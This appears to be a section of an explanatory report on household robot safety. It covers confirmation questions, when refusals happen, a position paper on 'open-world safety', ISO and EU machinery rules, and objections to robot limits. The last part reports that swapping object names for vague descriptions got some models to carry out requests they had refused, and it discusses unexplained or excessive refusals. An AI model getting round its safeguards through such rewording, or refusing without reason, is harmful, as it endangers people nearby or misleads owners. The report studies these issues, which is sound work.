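If the robot asked too many questions, the user would learn to agree without thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five requests in 1,000 are dangerous, and the robot asks about 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the others. It will ask about 54 questions, only four or five of them about a real danger. It would help to ask only before risky steps, as with pauses for previews.

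Help is more valuable if the robot can tell in time which attempts are likely to fail. In their simulation, Huang and colleagues could identify the riskiest attempts only afterwards. A busy parent may also be slower to help than their expert program.

### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing a task is simplest before the robot has started it. In Chang and colleagues' tests, 88% of the safety refusals came at the first step, before the arm had moved. If a child runs in front of a robot that is already carrying a hot drink, declining the task won't make the situation safe.

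Tsai and colleagues build their case for what they call open-world safety on situations like this. It is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. They argue that a household robot should keep protecting people, animals and property in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot finish its task. They describe three ways in which a robot with sensible safeguards could still fail to do so:

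- It misses a physical connection. A robot moves a lamp without touching the glass pitcher beside it, but the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle and drags it off the table.
- It forgets what happened earlier. An interruption stops it from rinsing paint out of a cloth, and it later uses the cloth to wipe a pale chair.
- It reacts too late. It stops for a person as quickly as it would with an empty container, but this one is full and the water flies out.

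A robot needs the right rule for the current situation, which Tsai and colleagues call protection validity, and it must still be able to obey that rule, which they call protection viability. They also want tests to give credit for "safe non-completion", such as leaving a drink on a table instead of delivering it. A test that counts only finished tasks would score this the same as spilling the drink on someone.

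They support the third point with another team's experiment on a real robot arm carrying water. When the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When its software allowed for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. In the extra 0.14 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would come 22 centimetres closer, so the robot would have to start braking earlier.

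The examples make a good case that checking each safeguard separately is not enough. The paper is less convincing about how to build a robot that meets its standard. It assumes the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. Chang and colleagues made every hazard visible from the main camera, but most models still failed to act on the hazards.

Tsai and colleagues argue that better robots will still need a separate effort on safety, because every robot eventually reaches the limit of its ability. A robot that can't deliver a drink, for example, may still be able to put it down safely. Greater ability seems to help, since three of the strongest models refused far more often than most of the others in the refusal tests. But GPT-6 Astra's results with poisons show that a capable model can still miss a whole kind of danger.

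### What standards and law require

Safety rules already account for people's mistakes under the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour, such as a child sitting on a robot vacuum cleaner. Which rules apply depends on where the robot works and when the manufacturer sells it.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main coverage |
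| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Current edition | Industrial robots |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Revision at final-draft stage in mid-2026 | Personal care robots |
| EU Machinery Directive (2006) | Applies until the new regulation replaces it | Machinery |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery, but not many household appliances |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also includes most of an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed when people and robots share a space. But it excludes service robots that interact with the public and consumer products for the home.

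Those robots fall under ISO 13482. Tsai and colleagues note that the 2014 edition covers hazards to people and, where relevant, pets and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The draft revision on the website of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) extends the standard to service robots in personal and commercial settings. ISO also has an early draft of requirements common to service and industrial robots, which specifies that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. This matters because some users, such as toddlers, cannot read warning labels.

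The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, tells the European Commission to consider foreseeable misuse when it decides which kinds of machine need special checks before sale. Several of its design rules would also protect someone who has misjudged a machine:

- An automatic machine may restart by itself only if this does not create a hazardous situation. A forklift that lowers its forks onto a man who has just cleared an obstruction would fail this test.
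- Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine.
- An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which is also what Tsai and colleagues want from a robot carrying water.
- If the power or network connection fails, the machine must not drop what it is holding.

According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, these rules apply from 20 January 2027. They exclude household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is presumably exempt, but a humanoid that does laundry is harder to classify. A separate law, the General Product Safety Regulation, covers consumer products, including those that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions even if the manufacturer did not intend them for consumers (European Union, 2026).

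Rules for the AI inside these machines will come later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The new law also says that AI intended only for convenience or automation does not perform a safety function. Software that detects people and stops an arm clearly performs one, but the model that decides where to put the medicine may not, although its mistakes could be just as harmful.

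### Objections to limits

Limits can themselves surprise people, as when Amazon's warehouse robots stopped for reflections on the floor. An unexplained refusal can also mislead an owner. If a robot will not put a bottle on a low shelf because it has detected a baby nearby, its owner may conclude that it cannot lift bottles.

Better design could prevent many of these surprises. A robot that starts slowing down several metres away seldom has to brake hard, and a model's refusal can include the reason. A sudden stop is usually less dangerous than a sudden movement, unless the robot is carrying something hot or someone is walking close behind it.

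People may also become careless around a robot that always stops for them. The people whose wearable device told them that a robot was giving way walked in front of it more readily. But if a limit prevents 90% of the collisions that would otherwise happen when people cross a robot's path, people would have to cross ten times as often to cause as many collisions as before.

Carelessness is more dangerous when the limit stops working, for example because dirt covers a sensor. The European Union addresses part of this problem by requiring a machine to stop, or be unable to start, if a component of a protective device fails. This rule does not help a worker who is used to robots that stop for him and steps in front of an ordinary forklift.

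The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can list every hazard in a home. Chang and colleagues began with 57 types of hazard but could test only 17, partly because their simulator could not represent hazards such as gas leaks or burning clothes. Even a much longer list might leave out a hazard like a lamp cord caught around a pitcher.

Limits on speed and force do not require a list of dangerous situations, because a slow, light arm cannot hit anyone hard, whatever the reason for its mistake. For other dangers, Tsai and colleagues would specify the outcome to prevent, such as spilling a hot drink on someone, instead of every situation that could lead to it. This makes the list shorter, but the robot still has to recognise when the outcome is likely.

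An owner can also tell the robot to stay away from whole categories of objects, such as medicines and knives. This would make the robot less helpful, and the rule would work only if the robot recognised the objects. In the refusal tests, replacing an object's name with a vague description, such as "the brown shape", led some models to carry out requests they had previously refused. GPT-6 Luna refused only 36% of these requests after the change, while the three strongest models still refused at least 92%. People often speak this vaguely without meaning to hide anything. Locking the medicine cupboard would keep the pills away from the robot even if the robot did not recognise them.
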